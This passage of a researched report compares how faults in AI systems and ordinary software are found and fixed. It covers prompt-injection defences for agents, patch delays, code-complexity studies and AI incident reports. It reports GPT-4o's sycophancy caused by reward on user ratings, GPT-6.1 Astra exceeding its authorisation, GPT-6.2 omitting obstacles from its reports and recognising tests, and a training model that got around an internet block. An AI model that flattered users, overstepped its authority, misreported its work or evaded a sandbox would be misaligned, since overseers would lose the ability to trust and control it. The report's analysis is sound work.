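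CaMeL, which works from a fixed plan, completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and blocked every attack of the kinds it was designed for. It used about 2.8 times as much text, which is a rough guide to the extra running cost. On AgentDyn it completed no tasks. Much of the difference arises because all of AgentDyn's tasks require an agent to change its plan partway through, compared with only six of AgentDojo's 97. The shop could probably plan most refunds in advance, but an assistant that arranges travel would often have to change its plan.

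Progent checks each action against a set of rules. Narisetty and colleagues tested it three times on a small open model with 7 billion weights. Progent reduced the attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an adaptive attack, designed to deceive it, succeeded 2.6% of the time. Tasks completed under attack fell from 45.2% to 27.1%, and each task needed about 15 times as many calls to a language model. Many of the extra calls came from using a model to write and update the rules, so an organisation that wrote its own rules could avoid some of them. The researchers work for a company that is developing this kind of defence, and they acknowledge that their adaptive attack may have been weak. Ma and colleagues offer some independent support for Progent. In their tests on GPT-4o mini, five defences kept the success rate of fixed attacks near zero, but only Progent also withstood adaptive attacks.

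On newer models, restrictions sometimes interfere much less with ordinary work. *Bounded Agents* (2026) compared Progent with a similar system on Claude Sonnet 4.6, using human-written rules. No attack succeeded against either, and under attack both completed about 59% of banking tasks and 87–88% of office tasks. *LivePI* (2026) reports that a defence with seven custom rules reduced attack success to zero on its tests with little effect on ordinary work. But the researchers chose the rules for the environments they were testing, and a business would have to anticipate its own risks.

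A restriction may also block legitimate work without any measurable security benefit. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), two recent models resisted all 20 attacks in a small banking test without any defence. A strict list of permitted actions reduced completion of legitimate tasks from 100% to 80%, because it blocked a first payment to a new recipient. The models still attempted some of the attackers' actions during the tests, and the list blocked those attempts.

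Whether a defence is worth its false refusals depends on how common attacks are. In Li and colleagues' tests with GPT-4o, DRIFT lost about 23 tasks in every 100 and prevented about 37 successful attacks in every 100 attempted. If one task in 1,000 contained an attack, DRIFT would lose about 23,300 tasks in every 100,000 and prevent about 37 successful attacks, or roughly 630 lost tasks for each attack prevented. If one task in ten contained an attack, it would lose only about six tasks for each attack prevented. Losing 630 tasks to prevent one attack might be acceptable for an agent that can empty a bank account, but not for one that answers questions about opening hours.

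None of these designs can guarantee that the model's judgement is sound. An agent told to add meeting requests from email to a calendar has to let the emails' contents determine what it does. The agent can ask the user to approve each action, but people who approve many actions may stop reading them carefully. Limiting an agent's actions also doesn't prevent a poisoned document from making its summary misleading. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (2026) argues that restrictions still help in such cases because they replace an open-ended decision with a few narrow ones that a person or model can check more easily.

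### Hosted models and downloaded copies

A hosted model runs on its supplier's computers, so the supplier can repair it for everyone at once. OpenAI did this when it gave all Atlas users the retrained agent. A supplier can also use what it learns from attacks on one customer to protect the others. But a business that has pinned an older version may miss the fix.

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. The supplier can publish a corrected version, but it can't change or recall the copies people already have. The consequences depend on who runs the copy. A shop that runs its own assistant would be the victim of a prompt injection, so it has good reason to install the new version. It is in much the same position as any business with a software patch to install, although it can also fine-tune the model or restrict its permissions without waiting for the supplier.

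Someone who wants a model's help with a crime has reason to avoid a corrected version that refuses more dangerous requests. They can keep the old version, or remove its safeguards by training it further. Publishing a corrected version doesn't change the copies people already have. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones, so the copies that developers can't repair include fairly capable models.

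Attackers can also study downloaded weights in private. Ma and colleagues note that some of the most powerful attacks require access to the weights, which makes them harder to use against a model whose weights the supplier keeps secret. Access also helps defenders, who can test a copy thoroughly before they rely on it.

### How long ordinary software stays unpatched

A complete fix protects only those who install it, and conventional software often goes unpatched for months. Part of the delay is the time it takes to write a patch, for which *The Secret Life of CVEs* (2025) found a median of 34 days. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026) examined 365 vulnerabilities whose first recorded fix came after public disclosure and found a median gap of 13.3 days. In a larger study cited by *Detecting Protracted Vulnerabilities in Open Source Projects* (2026), 26.4% of security issues still had no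 patch 30 days after disclosure.

The patch then has to reach products that include the faulty code. *Aftershock* (2026) tracked fixes from Linux, the operating system at the core of Android, to Google's Pixel phones. In 201 cases the fix arrived late. Of these, 39.3% were still unpatched after 30 days and 25.4% after 60. Another 196 cases still had no fix when measured. Most of the delay came after the patch had been written and added to Google's shared version of Linux for Android.

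Finally, organisations have to install the fix. Verizon's 2026 breach report covered vulnerabilities that attackers were known to be using, in more than 13,000 organisations. The security company Qualys contributed more than a billion repair records to the analysis (Abbasi, 2026, *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*). According to CyberScoop, the organisations fully fixed only 26% of the vulnerabilities in 2025, down from 38% a year earlier. The median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43, and these figures presumably exclude the many vulnerabilities that organisations had not fully fixed. Some faults last much longer. *Vulnerability Identification by Harnessing Inter-connected Multi-Source Information* (2026) describes an audit of 1,067 commercial programs, many of which still contained faults for which patches had been available since 2020.

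OpenAI and Anthropic have not said how long they take to release a fix after discovering an attack, so outsiders can't compare their speed with these figures. But a partial fix that reaches everyone at once can leave less risk than a complete fix that people install slowly. Suppose a hosted update blocks 80% of the attacks that used to work, leaving 20% of the original risk on the first day. A conventional patch that blocks every attack leaves more risk than this until 80% of users have installed it, assuming all users face equal risk.

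The hosted update may lose its advantage as attackers adapt. If they find new wordings and the update then blocks only 30% of attacks, the conventional patch does better once more than 30% of users have installed it. A shop can also remove the risk of SQL injection from its website by using parameterised queries throughout, however slowly other shops act. But if it rents a language model, updating promptly won't remove the remaining risk of prompt injection, so it also has to limit what the model is allowed to do.

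## Maintenance records and surveys of software and AI projects

Attack tests can show whether a repair works, but not how much effort it takes. Companies that maintain software often record working hours, defects and changes to the code. Researchers have used these records to test whether complex programs are harder to maintain. Much of this research covers ordinary software, which people can read line by line, so it shows how complexity affects maintenance when opacity is low.

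### What complexity cost one bank

In *Software Complexity and Software Maintenance Costs* (1990), an early version of a 1993 article, Banker, Datar and colleagues studied a regional bank with more than 10,000 programs, almost all written in COBOL, a language common in business. They examined 65 maintenance projects that the bank carried out on 17 of its systems between 1985 and 1987. The projects took about 1,000 hours on average.

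A large change to a simple program can take longer than a small change to a tangled one. To separate the two effects, the researchers fitted a formula of roughly this form:

hours = effect of the project's size + effects of staff and tools + lines of code changed × (effects of three complexity measures).

Two of the measures were the average length of a module (here, a separate file of code) and of a procedure (a block of code that the program runs as one step). The third was the share of statements that make the computer jump to a distant part of the code, since a reader has to keep both places in mind at once. The researchers ignored short jumps, which are easy to follow, and counted the distant ones by hand in about 1,500 modules.

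| Measure | Effect on an average project | Extra cost if the software is one standard deviation worse than average |
|---|---|---|
| Average module length | 0.6 hours less for each extra statement | 10% |
| Average procedure length | 15 hours more for each statement above or below 45 | 30% |
| Distant jumps | 140 hours more for each percentage point | 15% |

If a system's procedures averaged 55 statements instead of 45, an average project would take about 150 hours longer and cost $6,000 more at the bank's rate of $40 an hour. Banker and colleagues estimated that high complexity accounted for about 30% of the bank's maintenance costs.

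Procedures could be too short as well as too long, and projects on systems with longer modules took less time. The researchers suggest that when modules are very small, each change affects more of them and the programmer has to check more of the connections between them. Keeping every part small could therefore increase complexity by adding parts and connections.

The estimates are less certain than a sample of 65 projects might suggest. The study averaged complexity scores across each whole system, so it had at most 17 independent readings of complexity, and its formula had 14 explanatory terms. Some of the bank's major systems also dated from the mid-1970s and had a reputation for poor design. Old systems may cost more to change for reasons other than complexity, such as the departure of the people who wrote them.

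### Architecture, defects and staff turnover

A program can have simple procedures and still be hard to change because too many of its files depend on one another. In *System Design and the Cost of Architectural Complexity*, Sturtevant (2013) measured these dependencies in eight versions of one software firm's product and, according to his slides on the work, combined them with the firm's records of code changes, defects and staff. He also measured cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent routes through a piece of code. For a simple procedure, it equals the number of yes-or-no decisions plus one, so a refund check with three decisions scores four.

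Sturtevant found that differences in architectural complexity could account for a 50% drop in productivity, three times as many defects for a given amount of code, and a roughly tenfold increase in staff turnover. The first two effects would compound. For example, if a feature takes 100 hours to write in the simplest part of a product and has two defects that each take ten hours to repair, the total is 120 hours. If writing and repairs both take twice as long in the most complex part, and the feature has six defects there, the total is 320 hours.

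These differences are within a single product, so they don't reflect one firm having better programmers than another. But the firm did not assign work at random. The product's central files may contain its hardest features, which would be slow to change in any design. People may also have left for reasons that had little to do with the code.

The research group that developed the architectural measures has a commercial interest in them. It founded a company, Silverthread, which says it has helped more than 75 business and government customers measure such problems and estimate their cost.

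### Whether complexity measures are really measuring size

Long programs tend to score high on most measures of complexity, and they also contain more mistakes because there is more code to get wrong. A complexity measure can therefore seem to predict faults when it only reflects program length.

El Emam, Benlarbi and Goel (1999), in *The Confounding Effect of Class Size on the Validity of Object-oriented Metrics*, tested this on telecommunications software. A journal published their final version in 2001. The software consisted of 174 classes, which are bundles of data and the procedures (called methods) that work on them. The researchers recorded which classes had caused a failure in use, and fitted the formula

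ln(odds of a fault) = a + b × complexity measure + c × lines of code,

first without the last term and then with it. The odds are the probability of a fault divided by the probability of no fault. The table shows how the odds change when a class scores one standard deviation higher on each measure. A value of 1 means no change.

| Measure | Correlation with size | Odds multiplied by, ignoring size | Odds multiplied by, allowing for size |
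|---|---|---|---|
| Number of methods | 0.88 | 1.74 | 0.80 |
| Methods that a call to the class can trigger | 0.88 | 1.84 | 0.73 |
| Methods it adds to those it inherits | 0.86 | 1.98 | 0.97 |
| Links to other classes (coupling) | 0.46 | 1.39 | 1.02 |
| Lack of connection between its own methods | 0.24 | 1.33 | 1.11 |

None of the values in the last column differs reliably from 1. Size still multiplied the odds by 1.9 to 2.8, depending on which complexity measure was in the formula. Tahir and Xiao (2021) report that a later study, by Zhou and colleagues in 2014, also found that size substantially affected most such measures, and that both teams recommended allowing for size.

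The result does not prove that complexity is harmless. When a measure has a correlation of 0.88 with size, the data contain few long, simple classes or short, complex ones, so the effects of size and complexity are hard to separate. Coupling provides a fairer test because it overlaps less with size, but the published significance level implies that one extra standard deviation of coupling could change the odds of a fault by anything from a fall of about 30% to a rise of about 49%. El Emam and colleagues also reanalysed data on 32 classes from another telecommunications system and found that six design measures, including the number of states a class could be in, still predicted defects after they allowed for size.

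Researchers also disagree about whether to control for size at all. Evanco (2003), in *Comments on "The confounding effect of class size"*, objected that a confounder has to come before the thing it distorts, whereas many features of a design can be measured before anyone knows how long the code will be. Suppose a tangled design forces programmers to write an extra 500 lines, and those lines contain five faults. The design caused the faults, but holding size constant attributes them to length. If instead the task needed the extra lines under any design, holding size constant is correct. The statistics are the same in both cases, so researchers have to know why the code is long before they can decide whether to control for size.

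Dividing faults by lines of code does not fully solve the problem either. Banker and colleagues describe an earlier proposal that every module has some faults regardless of its length, perhaps where it connects to other modules, plus more faults for each line. With a fixed number a and a rate b, a module of L lines has

faults per line = a/L + b.

If a is 0.5 and b is 0.01, a 50-line module has 0.02 faults per line and a 500-line module has 0.011. The short module has almost twice as many faults per line, although both follow the same rule.

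### Programs that do the same job

Experiments can avoid part of this problem by giving people different programs that do the same job, and El Emam and colleagues review several. In one, students and professional programmers changed three versions of each of three applications. One version ran as a single long sequence, another called smaller procedures, and the third was object-oriented, with the work divided among classes. Both groups took longer to change the object-oriented versions, but the difference was smaller for the professionals.

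Another pair of experiments suggests why. People understood a small object-oriented program better than its conventional equivalent, probably because each class keeps its data and procedures together. With larger programs, people who read the object-oriented version did little better than chance on questions about it. Each class may have been clear, but the program's overall behaviour depended on interactions among many classes. An AI product could be hard to understand as a whole for the same reason, even if its prompt, retrieval and filters each make sense separately.

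Experiments on inheritance, which lets one class reuse code from another, gave conflicting results. In one set, programs with three levels of inheritance took less time to maintain than programs with none, while those with five levels seemed to take longer. Other researchers partly repeated the work and mostly found that inheritance slowed people down. In a survey of programmers, 55% agreed that the depth of inheritance affects how hard a program is to understand. Since the results conflict even for small programs with a single structural difference, anyone claiming that simpler code is easier to change needs to specify what kind of simplicity they mean.

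### Shortcuts that AI developers admit to

AI projects have shorter histories, and researchers have mostly studied them through code comments, which are notes that programmers write and the computer ignores. A comment such as "TODO: fix this properly" marks self-admitted technical debt, a shortcut that the programmer acknowledges in writing.

*Self-Admitted Technical Debt in LLM Software* (Selvanayagam, Ghaleb and Abdellatif, 2026) compared 477 public Python projects. A third were built around large language models (LLMs), a third used other machine learning and a third used neither. The researchers used a program to find code comments that admitted technical debt, and traced when each admission appeared and disappeared.

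| | LLM projects | Other machine learning | Other software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments that admit debt | 3.95% | 4.10% | 3.23% |
| Admissions per project | 125 | 40 | 25 |
| Files with an admission | 45.7% | 53.4% | 50.8% |
| Median time before a project's first admission | 492 days | 204 days | 1,005 days |
| Median time an admission lasts | 553 days | 401 days | 776 days |
| Admissions later removed | 49.1% | 53.9% | 55.8% |

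LLM projects have by far the most admissions per project but the fewest per file. The per-project figure is high partly because LLM projects contain about four times as many comments as the ordinary software.

Mistakes by the detection program could also explain the differences. When the researchers read 377 comments it had flagged in LLM projects, 44% did not admit any debt. Correcting for this would lower the LLM rate to about 2.2% of comments. The rate for ordinary software would fall to the same level if 32% of its flagged comments were mistakes. That lower error rate is plausible because the program learned mainly from traditional software, as Aljohani and Do (2025) point out in *PromptDebt*.

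The projects' different ages make the times hard to compare. The LLM projects began after November 2022, whereas the other machine-learning projects came from a collection covering 2015 to 2021. In an earlier study of that collection, a file typically went ten days before its first admission of debt. In the 2026 study, the figure was 441 days. Selvanayagam and colleagues attribute the increase to the projects maturing and discarding experimental files. If age can change the result 44-fold, it could easily explain why LLM projects seemed to stay free of debt more than twice as long as other machine-learning projects.

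The study claims that the first shortcut in a file is almost permanent, because developers later removed only 4.2% of first admissions in both LLM projects and ordinary software. The published counts do not support this. In ordinary software, a 55.8% removal rate for 14,805 admissions means about 8,260 removals. Only 432 of those were first admissions, so more than 7,800 removals would have to come from at most 4,446 later admissions. The two removal rates must therefore come from different ways of counting.

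Of 143 admissions in the comments that the researchers could classify, 32 belonged to types they considered new. In 16 of these, developers were waiting for an update to someone else's software, in nine they had worked around a fault or gap in such software, and in seven they had put off tuning the code for particular hardware. One programmer had written a makeshift replacement because Claude 3 had no official tokenizer, the program that splits text into the pieces a model reads. So at least 25 of the 143 problems depended on an outside supplier, and the projects' developers could not fully resolve them however readable their own code was.

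About 30% of the debt was in code for running and monitoring models and 23% in code for their initial training. The researchers conclude that operating the system produces more debt than the model's logic does. But the count includes only problems that programmers noted in code comments, and they can't attach comments to a model's weights. It therefore measures the condition of the surrounding software and doesn't show how hard an opaque model is to maintain.

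### Prompt debt

Aljohani and Do studied programs that send requests to language models from suppliers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. They began with 93,142 Python files from a collection compiled in January 2024. After they removed duplicate and other uninformative comments, 340,840 remained, and developers admitted technical debt in 6,042 of them (1.77%). This is less than half the rate for LLM projects in the 2026 comparison, but the two teams cleaned and searched the comments differently, so the difference is not evidence that debt grew.

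They then read a sample of 998 admissions:

| Type of debt | Admissions | Example of what the developer put off |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 66 | Refining a template |
| Model settings | 45 | Choosing how random the answers should be |
| Connecting frameworks | 43 | Replacing a value written directly into the code |
| Cost | 21 | Switching to a cheaper model |
| Further training or examples | 6 | Adding examples to a prompt |

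Only 181 of the 998 concerned language models specifically, and the rest were presumably much like shortcuts in any other program. Prompt debt was the largest type specific to language models, but it made up only about one in 850 of all the comments if the sample is representative. Among prompts with debt, 38.6% gave written instructions and 18.1% contained a few worked examples. Aljohani and Do call these techniques particularly vulnerable, but they may just be the most common ones.

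A low count could mean that prompts cause few problems or that developers don't notice them. Dingler (2026) argues in *From Prompt Engineering to Programmatic Prompting* that most prompt debt goes unnoticed. If a team has never written down what a prompt should achieve, it can't tell when a change makes the results worse, so it won't report the problem in a comment. This is an argument, not a measurement, but if it is correct, counts based on comments would be biased in favor of the least careful teams.

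Dingler also gives an economic reason for the lack of testing. Ordinary code tests cost almost nothing to rerun, whereas each test of a prompt uses a model that somebody has to pay for. The number of model calls is

test conversations × repeats of each × calls per conversation.

If the shop tests 500 conversations three times and its assistant makes four calls each time, one round takes 6,000 calls and costs $60 at an assumed cent per call. Testing twenty small edits a week properly would cost $1,200, so the shop might be tempted to try a few conversations by hand instead.

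Experience may not make up for missing tests. Dingler cites Liang and colleagues' study of twenty professional developers, in which even people who had written dozens of prompts did not learn to reliably predict how a model would respond.

These counts don't measure hours or money. Microsoft's incident records, described earlier, measured time, but they covered emergencies, not the routine work of revising prompts and replacing old models.

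### Whether AI tools make complex code cheaper to maintain

AI tools can now do part of the work of maintaining software, which might weaken the case for keeping code simple. Duplicated code, for example, would still be untidy but much less dangerous if a tool could reliably find every copy. Suppose a shop's refund limit appears in five files, so that anyone who changes one copy must also change the other four. If a programmer has a 90% chance of finding each of those, the chance of finding all four is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. With a tool that has a 99% chance of finding each, it rises to about 96%.

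The same tools may also produce more duplicated code. *Faster Code, Deeper Debt?* (Ehsani, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) reviews 104 sources on technical debt from AI-assisted programming. In one of them, the company GitClear analyzed 211 million lines of code from 2020 to 2024. Duplicated code increased, programmers more often rewrote code soon after adding it, and copying overtook the reuse of existing code for the first time. AI assistants spread during those years, but the way people work also changed in other ways, and the data end before the newest coding agents appeared.

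The wider evidence in the review is weak. Seventy-three of the 104 sources were blogs, industry reports and similar material, and Ehsani and colleagues found no standard way to measure debt in AI-written code. They worry that developers will accept code they don't fully understand, which would make later repairs slower. In one example, the AI programming assistant GitHub Copilot proposed a change to a public project, but the change referred to files that did not exist.

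Older code generators, which write routine code automatically, posed a similar problem. *Software Development Practices, Software Complexity, and Software Maintenance Performance* examined 29 projects and 23 applications at an American retailer, and found that applications built with a code generator tended to be more complex. That complexity matters little if people maintain only the description from which the generator produces the code. But Ehsani and colleagues note that a small change to an AI model's prompt or settings can produce a different program. Teams using AI therefore usually have to maintain the code itself.

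Total upkeep depends on how much code people write and how much upkeep each line needs. If AI tools double the amount of code and cut the upkeep of each line by 40%, total upkeep rises by 20%. If they cut it by 60%, the total falls by 20%. Readable code has an advantage here over prompts and weights because an AI tool can change it, run inexpensive tests, and show a person exactly which lines changed.

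### Cause and effect in maintenance records

A link between complexity and cost could also arise because maintenance makes software more complex. Banker and colleagues cite a theory by Belady and Lehman that each change to a program tends to damage its original design. A file with many faults needs many repairs, and those repairs make it more complex. Researchers who examined it later would find complexity and faults together even if the faults had come first.

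Anyone deciding whether to simplify an old system needs to know if its distant jumps cause the extra maintenance work. Suppose the bank would need 1,400 hours to remove enough of them to lower their share by one percentage point. If the jumps caused all of the extra work, each later project of average size would save 140 hours, and the bank would recover its time after ten projects. If they caused half of it, the bank would need 20 projects. If they were only a symptom of old age or a difficult task, the bank would never recover the time, and the rewriting might introduce new faults.

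Selvanayagam and colleagues selected projects that were still active, so their data exclude any that shut down because they became too expensive to maintain. If complexity made some of those projects too expensive, the data would understate how much it adds to maintenance costs.

A company could get better evidence by randomly choosing which of its systems to simplify, then comparing hours and regressions per fix between the two groups over the next few years. To learn about opacity, it would need a second comparison, in which similarly skilled teams maintain a readable system and a trained model that do the same job.

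## How faults in deployed AI were found and fixed

AI companies sometimes publish a report after a fault reaches users. Unlike most maintenance records, the better reports include when the fault began, who noticed it and how the company fixed it. One report from OpenAI and two from Anthropic are detailed enough to compare.

### ChatGPT's flattery, April 2025

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began updating GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. Researchers call this excessive eagerness to please "sycophancy".

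OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces a model's sycophancy to a change in training. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and the computer adjusts its weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. An update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour answers that agree with the user. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

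Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but nobody specifically flagged sycophancy. The company released the model because its other tests looked good. By Sunday 27 April, user feedback and the company's own monitoring had made the problem clear.

None of OpenAI's pre-release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI had also tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. But this trial relied heavily on users' ratings and preferences, and the training had rewarded the model for good ratings. A model that had learned to please people too much would do well in such a trial because of that fault, so adding more users would not have helped.

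OpenAI acted before it knew the cause. Late on Sunday it changed the model's standing instructions, which reduced much of the harm, and on Monday it began a rollback that took about 24 hours. On 2 May it published what it called an "early assessment" of the cause. To confirm which changes were responsible, it would have to train versions of the model with and without each one. An update with ten changes has 45 pairs to test, and 1,013 combinations of two or more.

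### Three bugs in Claude's servers, August and September 2025

In early August 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models began complaining that the answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes the decline to three bugs in the software that runs the models.

From 5 August, this software mistakenly sent about 0.8% of requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers that Anthropic had set up for much longer inputs. A routine change on 29 August greatly increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour. Follow-up messages usually went to the same wrong server, so some users had a much worse experience than others.

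On 25 August, a faulty setting on servers with Google's chips made the models likely to produce words that did not fit. Some people who asked questions in English got answers containing Thai or Chinese characters.

The remaining bug was in the software that picks each word at random from the more likely ones. On Google's chips, different steps rounded the words' probabilities differently, so the most likely word sometimes dropped out. Anthropic added a workaround in December 2024, then corrected the rounding in late August 2025 and removed the workaround, which no longer seemed necessary. But the workaround had also been hiding a second fault, in which a shortcut for finding the most likely words sometimes returned completely wrong ones. This was much like the correction cascade that Sculley and colleagues described, but in ordinary code.

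Users noticed the decline before Anthropic's tests detected it. The company opened an investigation in late August, when complaints became more frequent and persisted. Its benchmarks had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read.

A short calculation shows why a benchmark could miss the misdirected requests. Suppose Claude normally gets 80% of the questions right. To compare a run from before a change with one from after it, and for a drop of d to stand out as twice its standard error, each run needs about

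n = 4 × 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 / d² = 1.28/d² questions.

If the wrong server lowers the chance of a correct answer by ten percentage points, misdirecting 0.8% of requests lowers the overall score by 0.08 points, and detecting that drop takes about two million questions per run. If 16% of requests are misdirected, the score drops by 1.6 points, which takes 5,000 questions to detect. Engineers who test the wrong servers separately can detect the ten-point difference with about 130 questions. Averaging over all the servers makes the fault hard to detect, even if the software is easy to read.

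Claude also runs on three kinds of chip, and the symptoms varied by chip. Willison (2025), a programmer who commented on the report, had not realized how much complexity this added.

Anthropic reversed the faulty setting on 2 September, eight days after introducing it. It released a correction for the misdirected requests on 4 September, 30 days after the fault began, and this reached the last cloud service by 18 September. The word-picking bug was harder to diagnose because the same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and the bug behaved differently when engineers turned on debugging tools. They reversed the change that caused it for one model on 4 September and for another on 12 September. They also reversed it for Sonnet 4 as a precaution, although they never reproduced the bug there. Anthropic then replaced the shortcut with an exact calculation, which made the service slightly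 less efficient.

### Claude Code's decline, March and April 2026

Claude Code is Anthropic's tool for programmers. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces another wave of complaints to three changes in the product around the model:

- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium, because long reasoning sometimes made the program look frozen.
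- On 26 March, it tried to save time by deleting Claude's old reasoning once when a user returned after more than an hour. A bug deleted it again at every later turn.
- On 16 April, it told the model to keep text between actions to 25 words and final replies to 100 unless the task needed more.

Users noticed all three. Anthropic began investigating in early March but at first could not distinguish the complaints from the usual variation in feedback.

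Anthropic's tests had shown that medium reasoning gave slightly worse results, so the company had misjudged what users would accept. The deletion bug went unnoticed through several human and automated code reviews, tests and everyday use by staff. It appeared only in sessions that a user had left idle for more than an hour, and two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce. The limits on length passed weeks of testing, but when Anthropic later ran a broader set of tests, one showed a 3% drop in performance.

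Engineers took more than a week to find the cause of the deletion bug, even though the bug was in code they could read. They removed lines from the prompt and reran the tests to find the effect of the length limits.

Anthropic restored high reasoning on 7 April, corrected the deletion bug on 10 April and removed the length limits on 20 April. It also had two of its own models review the code changes that contained the deletion bug. Opus 4.7 found the bug when given enough of the related code, but Opus 4.6 did not. This suggests that newer models could make diagnosis easier. However, Anthropic already knew which changes were faulty, and it did not say how often the reviewer would wrongly flag sound changes.

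### A model that OpenAI did not release

A supplier that finds a fault before release can withhold the model. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been planned for October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within what users had authorised and reporting its work to them. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* adds that the model did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, which the original Wall Street Journal report did not identify.

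OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model would exceed its authorisation when faced with a difficult or impossible task. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. The next version, GPT-6.1, may have got worse at staying within its authorisation because it became more persistent. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that GPT-6.1 was less likely to ease off when a task became difficult, and that OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions.

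OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 50 days after announcing that it would withhold GPT-6.1. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) does not say whether the two share a base model, the network that developers train to act as an assistant. OpenAI may have kept the base model, the most expensive part of its work, and repaired what it had added later, or it may have replaced the model entirely.

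The reporting problem may not be fully fixed. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's safety report, which rates GPT-6.2 about level with GPT-6 on most alignment tests but more likely to omit known obstacles when it reports its work. Because the comparison is with GPT-6, it does not show how much OpenAI improved on the withheld version. GPT-6.2 also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, which makes good results less reassuring.

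### Where the faults were

| Fault | Location | Remedy | Time from release to remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's flattery | Weights | Prompt patch, then rollback | 3 days to the patch, 5 to the end of the rollback |
| Claude requests sent to wrong servers | Surrounding software | Patch | 30 days |
| Stray characters in Claude's answers | Surrounding software | Rollback | 8 days |
| Wrong words in Claude's answers | Surrounding software | Rollback, then patch | 9 to 17 days, depending on the model |
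| Less reasoning in Claude Code | Surrounding software (a setting) | Rollback | 34 days |
| Deleted reasoning in Claude Code | Surrounding software | Patch | 15 days |
| Length limits in Claude Code | Surrounding software (the prompt) | Rollback | 4 days |
| GPT-6.1 Astra exceeding its authority | Weights, presumably | Withdrawal | Never released |

Six of the seven faults that reached users were in the software around the model, so opaque weights did not directly cause most of them. OpenAI dealt with its one fault in the weights faster than Anthropic dealt with five of its six faults, because OpenAI could roll back without first diagnosing the fault. But OpenAI's explanation is also the least certain. Opacity seems to have made that fault harder to understand but not slower to remove.

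The model may still have made the faults in surrounding software harder to notice. A conventional program that loses part of its data often stops with an error message, but Claude kept working without its earlier reasoning and gave plausible but forgetful answers. Its answers also vary from one attempt to the next, so a user who gets a bad one can't tell whether anything has changed. In both reports, Anthropic says the early complaints were hard to distinguish from normal variation.

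Comparing the stray characters with the misdirected requests offers a limited test of this explanation. Anyone could see that the characters were wrong, and Anthropic removed them in eight days. The misdirected requests produced no obvious sign and lasted 30 days. However, the misdirected requests affected few people at first, and the stray characters appeared when complaints were already rising, so visibility may not explain the whole difference in duration.

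The length limits also show that a fault's location can be ambiguous. The sentence that set them was in the prompt and was quick to delete, but it did harm because of how the weights responded to it. Engineers had to discover that effect by experiment, so classifying this as a software fault understates how much work opacity caused.

### A conventional failure for comparison

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers that used its Falcon software. According to the company, the update referred to 21 pieces of information, but the program supplied only 20. When the program tried to read the missing one, Windows crashed. Earlier tests had allowed the 21st piece to have any value, so they did not reveal the mismatch. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers crashed.

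CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. But crashed computers often couldn't download the fix, so staff had to restart many of them by hand and delete the faulty file. About 99% of the Windows computers running Falcon were back online by 29 July.

| Failure | From release to withdrawal or correction | From then to recovery |
|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike's update | 78 minutes | About 10 days, for 99% of computers |
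| GPT-4o's flattery | About 4 days | About 24 hours |
| Claude's misdirected requests | 30 days | Up to 14 more days |

CrowdStrike discovered its fault much sooner than OpenAI did because crashed computers are obvious. It recovered more slowly because the damage was on its customers' machines, whereas OpenAI could change the model on its own servers. Both differences have little to do with opacity. Readable code did not prevent CrowdStrike's mistake, but it did let the company give an exact cause, which OpenAI could not do for its model's flattery.

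AI faults with a clear sign can also be detected quickly. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI model in training, not GPT-6.1, got around a block on internet access and contacted a public chatbot. A monitoring system flagged this after 15 minutes, according to Mint, and OpenAI stopped the training about two and a half hours later.

The comparison with CrowdStrike is still uneven. Anthropic's bugs were more like a fault that makes a conventional program give slightly worse results without crashing, such as one that makes a route planner suggest longer journeys. Such a fault could also last for weeks.

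### What the companies' reports leave out

None of the three reports gives the staff hours or money spent on diagnosis and repair. OpenAI did not say how many conversations the flattery affected or whether it harmed anyone. Anthropic gave the share of requests that went to the wrong servers, but not how much worse the answers were. It did not give the share of requests affected by the other two bugs of 2025.

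Even some of the dates differ between documents. On 9 September, Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a log written during the investigation, listed only two bugs, omitting the stray characters that the company had dealt with a week earlier. The log also gives 5 September as the end of the word-picking bug, but according to the later report, Anthropic reversed the change on 4 September for one model and 12 September for another.

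Outsiders can fill some of the gaps. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes an independent audit by Stella Laurenzo, who examined 6,852 records of Claude Code sessions containing 234,760 actions. She found that Claude had shifted from researching before it edited code to editing first. This broadly fits Anthropic's explanation, but Anthropic did not confirm all of her claims. One user claimed that the length limits stayed in the prompt after Anthropic said it had removed them. Others complained that Claude Code gave a cheaper model more work than they expected, and Anthropic's report did not discuss this. These two claims come from online forums and are much weaker evidence than the audit.

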